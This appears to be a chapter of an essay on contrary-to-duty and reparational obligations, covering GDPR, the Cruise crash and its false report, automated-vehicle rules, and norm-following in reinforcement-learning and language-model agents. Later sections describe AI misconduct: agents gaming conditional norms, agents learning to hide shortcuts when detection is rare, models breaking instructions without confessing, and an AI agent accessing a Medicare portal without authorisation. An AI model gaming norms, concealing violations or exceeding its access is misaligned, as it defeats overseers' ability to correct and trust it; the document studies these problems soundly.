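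Some formal work on contracts does not yet cover reparation. In *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026) extend a logic of action with actions that create duties, and give smart legal contracts (contracts that run as software) as one of their motivations. In their main example, unlocking a door creates a duty to lock it, and locking the door ends this duty. They state a theorem that a duty stays in force until someone fulfils it. This suits the buyer's debt, but missing a deadline has no further effect in their logic. They leave violations, contrary-to-duty obligations and reparations to future work, along with the specification of the contracts themselves.

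### Unlawfully processed data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a contrary-to-duty obligation. Article 5 requires organisations to process personal data lawfully, and Article 6 lists the possible grounds, such as the person's consent. Under Article 17, an organisation that has processed personal data unlawfully must erase them without undue delay.

Merging the two duties gives "process lawfully ⊗ erase". Suppose a shop sends advertising to thousands of people without any lawful ground and then deletes its mailing list. Under the chain, it has complied by reparation. But under the GDPR, the shop is still in breach after erasing the data. Article 82 entitles people to compensation for damage, and under Article 83 a supervisory authority can impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The authority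 takes into account what the shop did to limit the damage, so erasing the data can reduce the fine.

Governatori and Rotolo's merging rule causes this mistake because it turns every contrary-to-duty obligation into a reparation. They apply it to Forrester's story and obtain "do not murder ⊗ murder gently", which puts a gentle murderer in the same category as a buyer who pays with interest. Governatori was more cautious in 2014, when he called duties that make up for a violation "compensatory" and allowed that a norm can have this form without compensating for anything in law.

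The invented Privacy Act differs because section 2 explicitly makes destroying the information a defence. Whether a duty after a breach is reparational therefore depends on the law and cannot be determined from the form of the two clauses alone. Someone translating the GDPR should keep its two duties separate and reserve ⊗ for cases like section 2.

Article 18 of the GDPR also provides an alternative to erasure. If an organisation has processed a person's data unlawfully, she can oppose erasure and ask it to restrict the use of the data instead, for example because she needs them as evidence. John could choose between the cake and the apology, but the organisation has no such choice between erasing and restricting, because the decision is hers. Two chains in opposite orders would therefore misrepresent the rule.

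### Is a reparation just a price?

In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the duty to keep a contract at common law means "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it", and nothing else. On this view, the buyer has no duty to pay in March. She can pay then or in April, and the €100 of interest is the price of the extra month rather than reparation for a breach.

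Economists of law developed a related idea, efficient breach. Suppose a supplier agrees to sell a machine for €10,000 to a buyer who values it at €12,000, and a third party then offers €15,000. If the supplier breaks the contract and pays the buyer €2,000 in damages, the buyer is as well off as if she had received the machine. The supplier keeps €13,000 instead of €10,000, and the machine goes to whoever values it most. Defenders of efficient breach conclude that the law should not discourage such breaches.

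Governatori and Rotolo cite the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, who treated legal obligations as norms that stipulate sanctions. They describe the person addressed by a norm as having two options, to do what it requires or to accept the sanction. They call a contrary-to-duty obligation a special kind of exception to the primary obligation. But they insist that it neither cancels nor overrides the primary obligation, and that the options differ in how close they are to the ideal.

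When a contract sets a price for each option, the options are on the same level. If the contract let the buyer choose between paying €10,000 by 31 March and €10,100 by 30 April, she would comply fully either way, and we should write the duty as O(p ∨ q). With p ⊗ q, she complies fully only by paying €10,000 by 31 March.

This difference often has no practical effect, since the buyer pays the same amounts on the same dates, and a follower of Holmes could object that it never has any. But it matters when something else depends on whether she violated the contract, for example if another clause lets the supplier refuse credit to anyone who has ever paid late. It also matters when a court can order someone to perform a contract instead of awarding damages, as courts commonly do in sales of land.

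The Privacy Act provides the clearest example. If destroying the information were merely a condition of collecting it, any company willing to destroy what it collects would be permitted to collect personal information and, by section 3, medical information as well. The legal professionals rejected that conclusion. Governatori traces his paradox to the same confusion. A logic makes the violation itself permitted if it counts a repaired violation as a legal state and counts as permitted whatever happens in some legal state. He conjectures that every logic with both features, including standard deontic logic, has a version of the problem.

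A chain does not by itself discourage repeated violations. A buyer who pays every invoice a month late, always with interest, complies by reparation every time, and the supplier may come to regard the interest as the price of a loan. To make the twelfth late payment have worse consequences than the first, the parties have to add a clause.

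## Vehicles and robots after a rule is broken

An automated vehicle that has just hit something has a second or two to determine what it must do next, compared with the weeks a buyer has after missing a payment. It depends on rules that engineers wrote in advance. Its software also has to establish what has happened, whereas the logics of conditional obligation take the facts as given.

### The Cruise crash

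On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco against a red light. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company that General Motors mostly owned. The taxi hit her, stopped, started again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) later published an analysis of the crash by Exponent, an engineering firm, with the following timings:

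| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph. The taxi is doing about 18 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane. |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer to the right. |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops. |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, and reaches 7.7 mph. |
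| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and orders an immediate stop. |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest. |

To avoid hitting her, the taxi would have had to start braking as soon as she landed in its lane. A human driver takes between 1.1 and 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. If so, the taxi's duty to stop was an ordinary conditional duty, like that of a careful driver who hits a pedestrian running into the road, and did not arise from a breach of its own. The taxi's failure came after the collision, when an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

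### A default response under a false picture

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, explains how the software chose what to do after a collision. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stop and stay where it was, depending on what it had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed.

After a minor side impact, a car ought to pull over, because stopping in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. If it has hit a person head-on, it ought to stay where it is, because the person may be underneath. We can write these rules as two conditional obligations, O(pull over/side impact) and O(stay/frontal impact), and they do not conflict.

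The software applied the first rule to a frontal impact. Just before the collision, the taxi's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software located her at the side of the car. It also failed to recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, because its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The software had trouble classifying her as a pedestrian, but this made no difference because it responded to hitting any small object as it would to hitting a person.

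In terms of factual detachment, the software combined a reasonable conditional obligation with a false fact. A better logic would not have helped, because every logic that allows factual detachment would have yielded the same conclusion from the same input. The software lacked a good rule for uncertainty about the facts. If dragging someone is a thousand times worse than blocking a lane, the car ought to stay put whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about one in a thousand, even if a side impact is far more likely. Human drivers' duty to investigate before moving works in a similar way.

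The taxi finally stopped because of a rule meant for malfunctions. The woman's body had slowed its left rear wheel, and the software treated the difference in speed between the wheels as a malfunction.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and wrote an update that would have kept the taxi where it was. It estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

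### Stop, help, warn and report

Road law imposes duties on everyone involved in a crash, whoever caused it. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires them to stop as soon as they can do so without creating additional danger, try to keep traffic safe at the scene and, if someone is hurt, notify the police. California requires drivers to stop immediately after a crash that injures someone, identify themselves and give reasonable help, including arranging transport to a doctor. The police cited the driver of the Nissan, who had fled, for violating the duty to stop.

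These laws address a driver. When nobody is driving, the duties have to go to different parties:

| Duty | With a driver | With nobody driving |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The driver brakes | The software brakes, and the company answers for it |
| Help | The driver calls an ambulance and does what she can | Remote staff can call for help, and others have to travel to the scene |
| Warn | The driver switches on the hazard lights and warns other traffic | The software or remote staff |
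| Report | The driver reports to the police | The company reports to the police and its regulators |

When duties are split among several people, so is the knowledge needed to fulfil them. Cruise's first team reached the scene within 10 to 15 minutes, and one contractor saw blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the taxi. According to interview notes, one remote operator had been able to see and hear the bumps, although the law firm that investigated for Cruise could not confirm this. None of this reached the company's leadership that night, whereas a driver who stopped and got out would have known it immediately.

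The duty to report has its own contrary-to-duty obligation, which is to correct a wrong report. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, but the report the company filed that afternoon left it out. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, adds that Cruise gave the regulator a full video the same day but did not correct the account in its ten-day report. Sending the video arguably partly made up for the omission, but it did not fulfil the duty to give a complete written account.

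NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required a plan for better reporting. In the criminal case, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, cooperate with investigators and set up a compliance programme. If it failed to do so within three years, prosecutors could pursue the original charge. This resembles a reparational chain, except that the last step gives prosecutors a power instead of imposing another duty on Cruise, much like the supplier's right to terminate the contract with a buyer who never pays.

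### The rules in late 2026

A minimal-risk manoeuvre brings an automated vehicle to a reasonably safe stop. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, requires cars that keep their own lane on motorways to be able to perform one. The driver must take over when the system asks. If she doesn't, the car starts the manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request, and slows to a standstill with its hazard lights on. The regulation therefore specifies what the car must do when the driver breaks her duty to take over.

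The name can mislead, because which manoeuvre carries the least risk depends on the situation. The Cruise taxi dragged the woman while carrying out a manoeuvre of this kind, which was meant to get the car away from moving traffic.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how an authorised car drives itself. A person who could take the wheel is generally immune from prosecution for what the car does while driving itself, but keeps other duties, such as having insurance. If there is no such person, a licensed operator oversees the journey. When a car does something that would be an offence if a human were driving, the authorities can fine the responsible company, order it to comply, or issue a redress notice, which can require it to put right, or compensate for, the harm the car caused. The Act therefore explicitly creates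 reparational obligations. The government has aimed to bring the whole scheme into operation in the second half of 2027.

Since July 2026, a California police officer who observes an alleged traffic violation by a driverless car has been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer, under the state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The manufacturer has 72 hours to forward the notice to the department, or 24 hours if the officer has marked the case as dangerous. If it doesn't, it may lose its permit or have it restricted.

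Unlike a driver's fine, the notice starts a review, and any duty to make changes falls on the company. A department spokesperson explained in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* that "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". This makes sense for software, since if one car makes a mistake, the rest of the fleet probably would too. But the notice provides nothing for a person the car has harmed, who has to rely on other law.

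The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also describes duties that apply in emergencies. Companies must answer calls from police officers and firefighters within 30 seconds. If local officials close an area because of an emergency, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. But a car that has just hit someone in the closed area ought to stay where it is, so the company's code needs to make an exception to the duty to leave, or at least give it a lower priority than the duty not to drag anyone.

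The department can also restrict where a company operates. In November 2026, it banned the cars of Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the US, from California's freeways. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and that another reportedly failed to comply with a police vehicle that was slowing traffic. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that similar incidents occurred in May, and that the department based its decision on the recurrence. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. This is one way to deal with the buyer who pays every invoice late, since repeated violations lead to a consequence that a single one did not.

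### Encoding the rules of the road

Hanif Bhuiyan, Guido Governatori and colleagues translated Queensland's rules on overtaking into defeasible deontic logic. Under these rules, a driver must not overtake unless she has a clear view of approaching traffic and can do so safely. She must not pass on the left, except in certain cases, such as when the other vehicle is signalling and turning right from the centre of the road. Defeasible logic suits this structure because the exception can override the general ban. Words such as "safely" are harder to formalise, and the researchers had to define them so that a program could check them against data about the car and its surroundings. They ran 40 experiments on eight traffic scenarios and concluded that their method was promising for checking whether a car's manoeuvres comply with the rules.

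Knowing that a manoeuvre broke a rule is not enough to decide how to recover from it. Suppose a car pulls out to overtake without a clear view, and a lorry then appears. The program can report the violation, but whether the car ought to brake and drop back or finish overtaking depends on speeds and gaps that the ban on pulling out does not mention. The logic can attach recovery duties to the ban with Governatori's operator ⊗, but somebody would have to work out what those duties are.

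In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy took a different approach, which they called rulebooks. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that scores every possible trajectory, giving zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. The rulebook also ranks the rules by importance, though it may leave some unranked. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a more important rule.

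For example, a rulebook might rank not dragging anyone above not blocking traffic. If someone is under the car, staying put violates only the second rule and pulling over violates only the first, so staying put is better. If nobody is under the car, pulling over violates neither rule and is better. The rulebook gives the right answer in both cases, but the Cruise taxi would still have pulled over, because its software would have scored the trajectories on the assumption that the woman was beside the car.

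A rulebook needs no special rules for what to do after a violation, because the car chooses the best of the trajectories that are still possible. This closely resembles Hansson's clause for conditional obligation. The result depends on how a rule measures violations. Suppose a car has briefly driven at 80 km/h where the limit is 50. If the rule measures the total time and distance over the limit, every further second of speeding makes the trajectory worse, so the car ought to slow down. If the rule measures only the highest speed reached, continuing at 80 adds nothing to the violation, so the rule gives the car no reason to slow down, which the engineer who chose this measure did not intend.

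### Danger that somebody else has caused

Cars also have to respond to other people's violations. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed a model for this in 2017, which they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For two cars driving in the same direction, it defines a safe distance as:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/2b − v₂²/2c

or zero if this is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ the speed of the car in front, and ρ the response time of the car behind. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as possible, at rate c. The car behind accelerates at rate a during its response time and then brakes at rate b, which is the least it must manage.

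Suppose both cars are driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), ρ is half a second, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and c is 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If another driver cuts in 25 metres ahead, the distance is too short. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and a proper response is then required. Here, the car behind may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² for half a second, and must then brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the distance is safe again.

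This duty applies even though the other driver caused the danger by wrongly cutting in, and a car that fails to respond properly shares responsibility for a collision. The duty also applies when no one has done anything wrong. If the front car brakes for a red light, for example, the distance may become too short, and the car behind has to brake in the same way. The duty is therefore not strictly a contrary-to-duty obligation, although it often functions as one.

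One advantage of RSS is that the car can react without first deciding who is at fault. It only has to measure positions and speeds, though an error in these would make it respond as badly as the Cruise taxi did when it wrongly detected a side impact. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues show that there are no collisions if every car responds properly and the assumptions about braking hold. RSS has no rules for what to do after a collision, so it could not have determined whether the taxi should pull over.

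### Rescue robots that keep to the rules

A robot may also have to break one duty to fulfil another. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) studies this with a simulated rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid. Each of five victims must be picked up within 45 units of time, and a user assigns one of them to the vehicle, which can carry two people at once. Entering a cell in a hazardous area counts as a violation.

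They compared five agents on the same 1,000 random scenarios:

- The amoral agent heads straight for the assigned victim, through hazards if necessary.
- The utilitarian agent also picks up other victims nearby when this increases a score for rescues, deaths, time and exposure to hazards.
- The deontic agent goes for the assigned victim and avoids hazards.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent avoids hazards and also picks up others.
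- The dutiful agent does the same, but only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

In one condition, crossing a hazardous cell took six units of time instead of one. In the other it cost no extra time, and the results for that condition show most clearly what following the rule costs:

| Agent | Rescues the assigned victim | Enters hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 100% | Yes |
| Utilitarian | 63.3% | Yes |
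| Deontic | 81.1% | Never |
| Utilitarian-deontic | 50.7% | Never |
| Dutiful | 81.1% | Never |

The dutiful agent rescued 1.54 victims on average and the utilitarian-deontic agent 1.36, so keeping the commitment to the assigned victim did not mean saving fewer people. When hazards slowed the agents down, the deontic agent reached the assigned victim in 81.3% of scenarios and the amoral agent in 72.6%, because the amoral agent lost time in the hazards.

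The study does not test what an agent does after a violation. Three of the agents never break the rule, so they never need a contrary-to-duty obligation. The other two do break it, but the experiment only counts their violations, and neither agent has a rule for what to do next. The "repairs" that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe are changes to the agents' list of tasks and do not make up for a violation. The utilitarian agent's score includes 100 points for each victim it rescues, with deductions for time and hazard exposure.

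Contrary-to-duty obligations would still be useful in this simulation. The amoral agent always reached the assigned victim, so there was a route through the hazards in the 18.9% of scenarios in which the deontic agent failed. A user might want the rule "if you enter a hazardous area, leave it by the shortest way", which has the same form as the rule about gentle murder. The utilitarian-deontic agent breaks its commitment by leaving the assigned victim behind in almost half of the scenarios, and it has no duty to tell the user, who could send someone else if told.

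Researchers could easily test such rules by starting the vehicle inside a hazardous area, or by making a violation unavoidable, and comparing agents that have a rule for this situation with agents that don't. All five agents follow hand-written rules rather than learned policies, so their designers could at least say in advance which rule should apply.

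## Learning agents and language-model agents after a violation

Unlike the simulated rescue agents, a reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number its designers assign to what it does. The obvious way to teach it a norm is to reduce the reward when it breaks the norm.

### Why a penalty is not a reparational norm

Suppose a delivery robot can save time by driving across a flower bed. The shortcut earns it 10 points, the penalty for crossing is 3, and replanting the flowers costs 1 point in lost time. The table shows its total under this penalty and three alternatives:

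| What the robot does | Penalty of 3 for crossing | Penalty of 12 for crossing | 3 for crossing, 5 for not replanting | 12 for crossing, 5 for not replanting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crosses and replants | 6 | −3 | 6 | −3 |
| Crosses and does not replant | 7 | −2 | 2 | −7 |

With a penalty of 3, the robot crosses the flower bed and leaves the flowers crushed. A penalty of 12 keeps it on the path, but if a fallen tree forces it across the flowers, it still won't replant them. Replanting would lose it another point without recovering any of the penalty, so a larger penalty wouldn't make it replant either.

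The duty to replant therefore needs its own penalty, which must be larger than what the robot loses by replanting. If the penalty for crossing stays at 3, the robot crosses and replants the bed every day, so the 3 points work as a price, like the late buyer's interest. Only the last column matches the norms' ranking, with keeping to the path first, crossing and replanting second, and crossing without replanting last.

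Even then, the reward does not distinguish a violation from a practical drawback. A three-point penalty has the same effect on what the robot learns whether it is for crushing flowers or draining the battery. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) makes the related criticism that an agent trained on rewards can justify its decisions only by pointing out that it maximised the reward. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) keeps the agent's mission separate from its norms, because designing a reward that balances obligations and permissions is "full of pitfalls".

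The robot also needs a record of the breach. A reinforcement-learning agent usually chooses its action from its current state alone. If the state contains only the robot's position, a robot that crossed the flowers and one that went round them are in the same state when they reach the gate, so either both will turn back to replant or neither will. The state has to include whether the robot has crushed any flowers and whether it has replanted them since.

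### A rule engine that picks the least bad action

One way to avoid putting norms into the reward is to check the agent's actions while it runs. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, built a "normative supervisor" that does this for an agent playing Pac-Man. The agent collects food pellets in a maze with two ghosts. After eating a power pellet, it can eat the ghosts for a while and earns 200 points for each. The main norm in the experiments is that it must not eat ghosts.

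At every move, the supervisor does the following:

1. It translates the positions in the maze into facts, and the norms into rules of defeasible deontic logic.
2. A theorem prover derives which moves are forbidden. Any move that could lead to eating a ghost counts as forbidden, since the ghosts move at random.
3. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the agent takes whichever remaining move it has learned to prefer.
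4. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor gives each one a score, which is the number of rules that the move applies minus the number it defeats. The agent chooses among the moves with the highest score.

Without the supervisor, an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts ate 1.74 of them per game on average and won 90.9% of 1,000 games. With the supervisor, it ate 0.04 per game and won 90.7%. According to the test logs, the agent was trapped between two vulnerable ghosts in nearly all the remaining violations.

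The supervisor can also handle a contrary-to-duty obligation. Neufeld and colleagues added the rule that if the agent does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still, modelled on Forrester's gentle murder. They tested it on a recorded situation in which the agent could not avoid the risk of eating a ghost. With the added rule, moving west or east broke two rules and stopping broke one, so the supervisor recommended stopping. As in Hansson's truth condition, the choice was the best of the options that remained when the ideal was unavailable.

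The score is a crude measure of what is best, however, because it weights every rule equally. A supervisor for a car would treat parking illegally as no better than driving into someone if each broke one rule. The score would also depend on how the rules are worded, since splitting one prohibition into two would double its weight.

Another weakness is that the supervisor looks only one move ahead, and the agent's learned preferences take no account of what the supervisor will forbid. When the researchers also banned entering the cells with the power pellets, the agent won only 13.9% of its games, though it could still have won without the pellets. Sometimes it kept trying to make a forbidden move and stood still until a ghost ate it. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) therefore used the supervisor during training to decide when to punish the agent.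 This method treats avoiding violations and playing well as separate objectives, and it reportedly works whatever the size of the punishment.

### Restraining bolts

Running a theorem prover at every step of training is slow. A faster method uses the "restraining bolt", which De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in Star Wars. An authority writes its requirements as formulas of temporal logic, and the agent receives extra reward for satisfying them. A program turns each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as events happen. The agent's state includes the states of these automata, which gives it the record of past events that the delivery robot lacked.

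Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that rewarding compliance creates bad incentives when norms are conditional. The formula "always, if there is a tree here, do not cut it" is true wherever there are no trees, a familiar problem with the material conditional. The agent earns a reward for every step when it is not near a tree, so it learns to stall. In their example, the reward had to exceed 103.1 for the agent to leave the tree alone, but had to be below 60.0 for it to finish its journey. They instead penalised violations and gave no reward for compliance.

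In Neufeld and colleagues' test game, a merchant gathers wood and ore and carries them to a market through areas where bandits attack. The merchant ought not to enter a dangerous area, and if he enters one and is attacked, he ought to hand over his goods. If we combined the two norms into one temporal formula, the second would add nothing, just as O(¬g → ¬t) adds nothing to Og in SDL. Neufeld and colleagues therefore gave each norm its own penalty, 5 points for entering and 120 for keeping the goods.

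On a map where the merchant had to pass through one dangerous area, he handed over his goods there and then avoided a second area, although the route through it would have earned him more. He avoided it only because the researchers reset the automaton after each violation. Without the reset, the automaton would have stayed in its violation state and punished him whether or not he entered the second area, so he would have had no incentive to avoid it.

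The researchers had found the penalties of 5 and 120 by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan later treated each norm as a separate objective and computed the smallest penalties that work, which were 2.9 and 67.7 for the same two norms. The second penalty is large because the merchant gives up so much by surrendering his goods. They also proved that the resulting behaviour minimises violations in the order of priority the designer has set. However, the count of violations is discounted over time, so an agent could lower its count by putting a violation off. With a typical discount factor of 0.9 per step, a violation ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

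Computing exact penalties for one pair of conflicting norms in this small game took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) instead searched for penalties that work well enough, and trained neural networks to play Pac-Man with them. They also relaxed the strict priorities, because a self-driving car that puts avoiding collisions strictly above everything else would never drive.

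To make violations unavoidable, they combined the ban on eating ghosts with a more important duty to eat one before the score reaches 100. A third norm required the agent to give up a turn after eating a ghost. With the better of their two learning algorithms, the results per game were as follows:

| Norms in training | Failures to eat a ghost in time | Ghosts eaten | Failures to give up a turn |
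|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 3.64 | 3.39 |
| Eat one ghost early, otherwise none | 0.04 | 1.03 | Not required |
| The same, and give up a turn after eating one | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.003 |

After eating a ghost, the trained agent failed to give up its turn only about 0.3% of the time. Giving up a turn loses the agent only one point and does not repair the harm to the ghost. The agents also had accurate information about when they had eaten one. Neufeld and colleagues say that agents must learn to recognise such events, for example from images, before the method can be used in practice. When they trained agents on images of the game, still with accurate records of violations, the agents failed to learn the sets of conflicting norms, including the set with the duty to give up a turn.

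A low violation rate in ordinary play is weak evidence that an agent will follow a duty that rarely applies. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a more direct test. If an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full, and ought to order more medicine if it is not full, the tester puts the agent in the states that follow a violation and checks whether the second obligation holds from there.

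### An agent with advisors

Norms for a real agent come from several people who may disagree. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), proposes a pipeline for this situation, called π-NoCCHIO. The learning agent plays Pinocchio, and a group of advisors plays Jiminy Cricket. Each advisor represents a stakeholder, such as the user, the manufacturer or the police, and puts forward arguments about whether a norm applies in the present situation. A symbolic reasoning engine weighs the arguments and decides whether the agent has violated the norm, and the agent learns from the engine's verdicts. Because writing all the arguments by hand would be laborious, Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data.

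The thesis identifies a problem it calls norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game the norms, for example by bringing about the conditions under which a norm no longer applies. Suppose a car may exceed the speed limit when it is late for a hospital appointment. An agent that likes to drive fast could learn to set off late. Its speeding would then be permitted, so neither a penalty for violations nor a contrary-to-duty obligation would affect it.

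### Language models and their own misconduct

A language-model agent receives its norms mostly in ordinary language, so a rule engine would need someone or something to translate them. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) had language models translate 103 short arguments into formal logic, which a theorem prover then checked. They compared first-order logic, SDL, Åqvist's system E and the Carmo–Jones logic. The best result, 77.67%, came from GPT-4o with SDL, the logic that fails on Chisholm's story. We can learn little about breaches from this result, since the examples mostly concern conflicting reasons, defaults and permissions. More malformed translations also hurt the results for the two conditional logics, and both language models are now old.

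Developers more often train the model to respond to its own misconduct directly. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude ought not to engage in rogue behaviour, which roughly means acting on its own in ways that people cannot correct or control. If Claude discovers that it has done so anyway, it ought to stop and address what it did. It also ought to report rogue behaviour, its own or another AI's, to the people it works for, even if they haven't asked.

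These are contrary-to-duty obligations, but not clearly reparational ones, because the constitution does not describe a report as making up for the misconduct. It also does not specify the order in which Claude should act. If an agent has deleted files without permission, restoring them might involve another unauthorised step, so it would usually be safer to stop and report before attempting a repair.

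The constitution also covers breaches by other people. If someone has stolen the model, Claude ought to withdraw its help and become passive, but it still has duties not to deceive people, sabotage their work or resist being shut down.

It is difficult to teach an agent to report its own violations with a single reward. Suppose the penalty for a shortcut is 12 points, but the developer notices only one unreported shortcut in five. The expected penalty is 2.4 points if the agent stays silent and 12 if it reports the shortcut, so it learns to stay silent.

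OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025) addresses this by rewarding the answer and the confession separately. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking has answered, it is prompted to list the instructions it was supposed to follow and report whether it followed them. A grader rewards the confession only for its honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting to a shortcut.

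In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure includes cases in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations that went unconfessed was higher. The method also covers only part of what the constitution asks for, because the model confesses when asked but does not have to stop or repair anything.

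### What the developer owes

Under the constitution, Claude is to report to the people it works for, and anyone else who needs to know depends on them to pass the report on. In June 2026, an AI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. The developer discovered the access in August and notified the government on 10 September.

There were two delays between the breach and the notice. The first, between access and discovery, lasted at least a month. The developer could not notify the government of something it did not know about, so its relevant duty in this period was to monitor its agents well enough to find out. That is a primary obligation, and the duty to notify is of little use without it. An agent that reported its own access immediately would have prevented this delay.

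The second gap lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August the discovery was made. By then the breach was settled and known, and only the developer could act on it. Whether that was too long depends on the rule. For comparison, the GDPR generally requires an organisation to notify the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach. A duty to notify that has no deadline is hard to violate, because the developer can always say that it is still investigating.

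### Does teaching amends invite violations?

An agent trained to respond well to its own violations may come to regard violations as acceptable if the reward for making amends makes them worthwhile. In the flower bed example, suppose the penalty for crossing is 12 and, instead of punishing the robot for not replanting, the designer gives it 5 points for replanting. Crossing and replanting then earns the robot 10 − 12 + 5 − 1 = 2 points, which is more than it gets for keeping to the path.

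A penalty for failing to make amends cannot have this effect. It lowers the total for crossing without replanting and leaves the other totals unchanged, so the highest total the robot can get by crossing either falls or stays the same. This is a good reason to prefer penalties to rewards here, as Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan do. The confession method uses a reward, but a model that followed its instructions can earn it equally well by truthfully reporting that it did. The reward therefore gives the model no reason to break them.

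The 2022 Pac-Man experiments by Neufeld and colleagues provide a little evidence, since they also tested norms that relaxed after a violation. Under one set, an agent that had eaten a ghost could eat any others, and under another it could eat only ghosts of the same colour. The agents violated these norms 55 and 57 times in 1,000 games, compared with about 43 times under the plain ban. The researchers attribute the increase to the extra reward available after a first violation. These counts are small enough that the difference could be chance, and the norms gave agents a permission after a violation rather than a further duty.

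The 2026 results are more relevant to the question. When Neufeld and colleagues added the duty to give up a turn, the agent ate 1.10 ghosts per game instead of 1.03. But they searched for suitable penalties separately for each set of norms, so the new penalties, rather than the new duty, may have caused the increase. A fair test would keep the penalty for eating ghosts fixed and add only the duty to give up a turn.

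Language models also learn from examples and descriptions, which raises a further difficulty. A model that has read thousands of stories in which an assistant breaks a rule and then apologises gracefully might learn how to apologise, or it might learn that assistants break rules. The argument about penalties does not rule out the second outcome, because it assumes an agent that only compares totals. But a model that has never seen a good response to a violation has no example to follow when it breaks a rule. A developer could find out which effect is stronger by training two copies of a model, one with such examples and one without, and comparing how often each breaks a rule and what it does afterwards.
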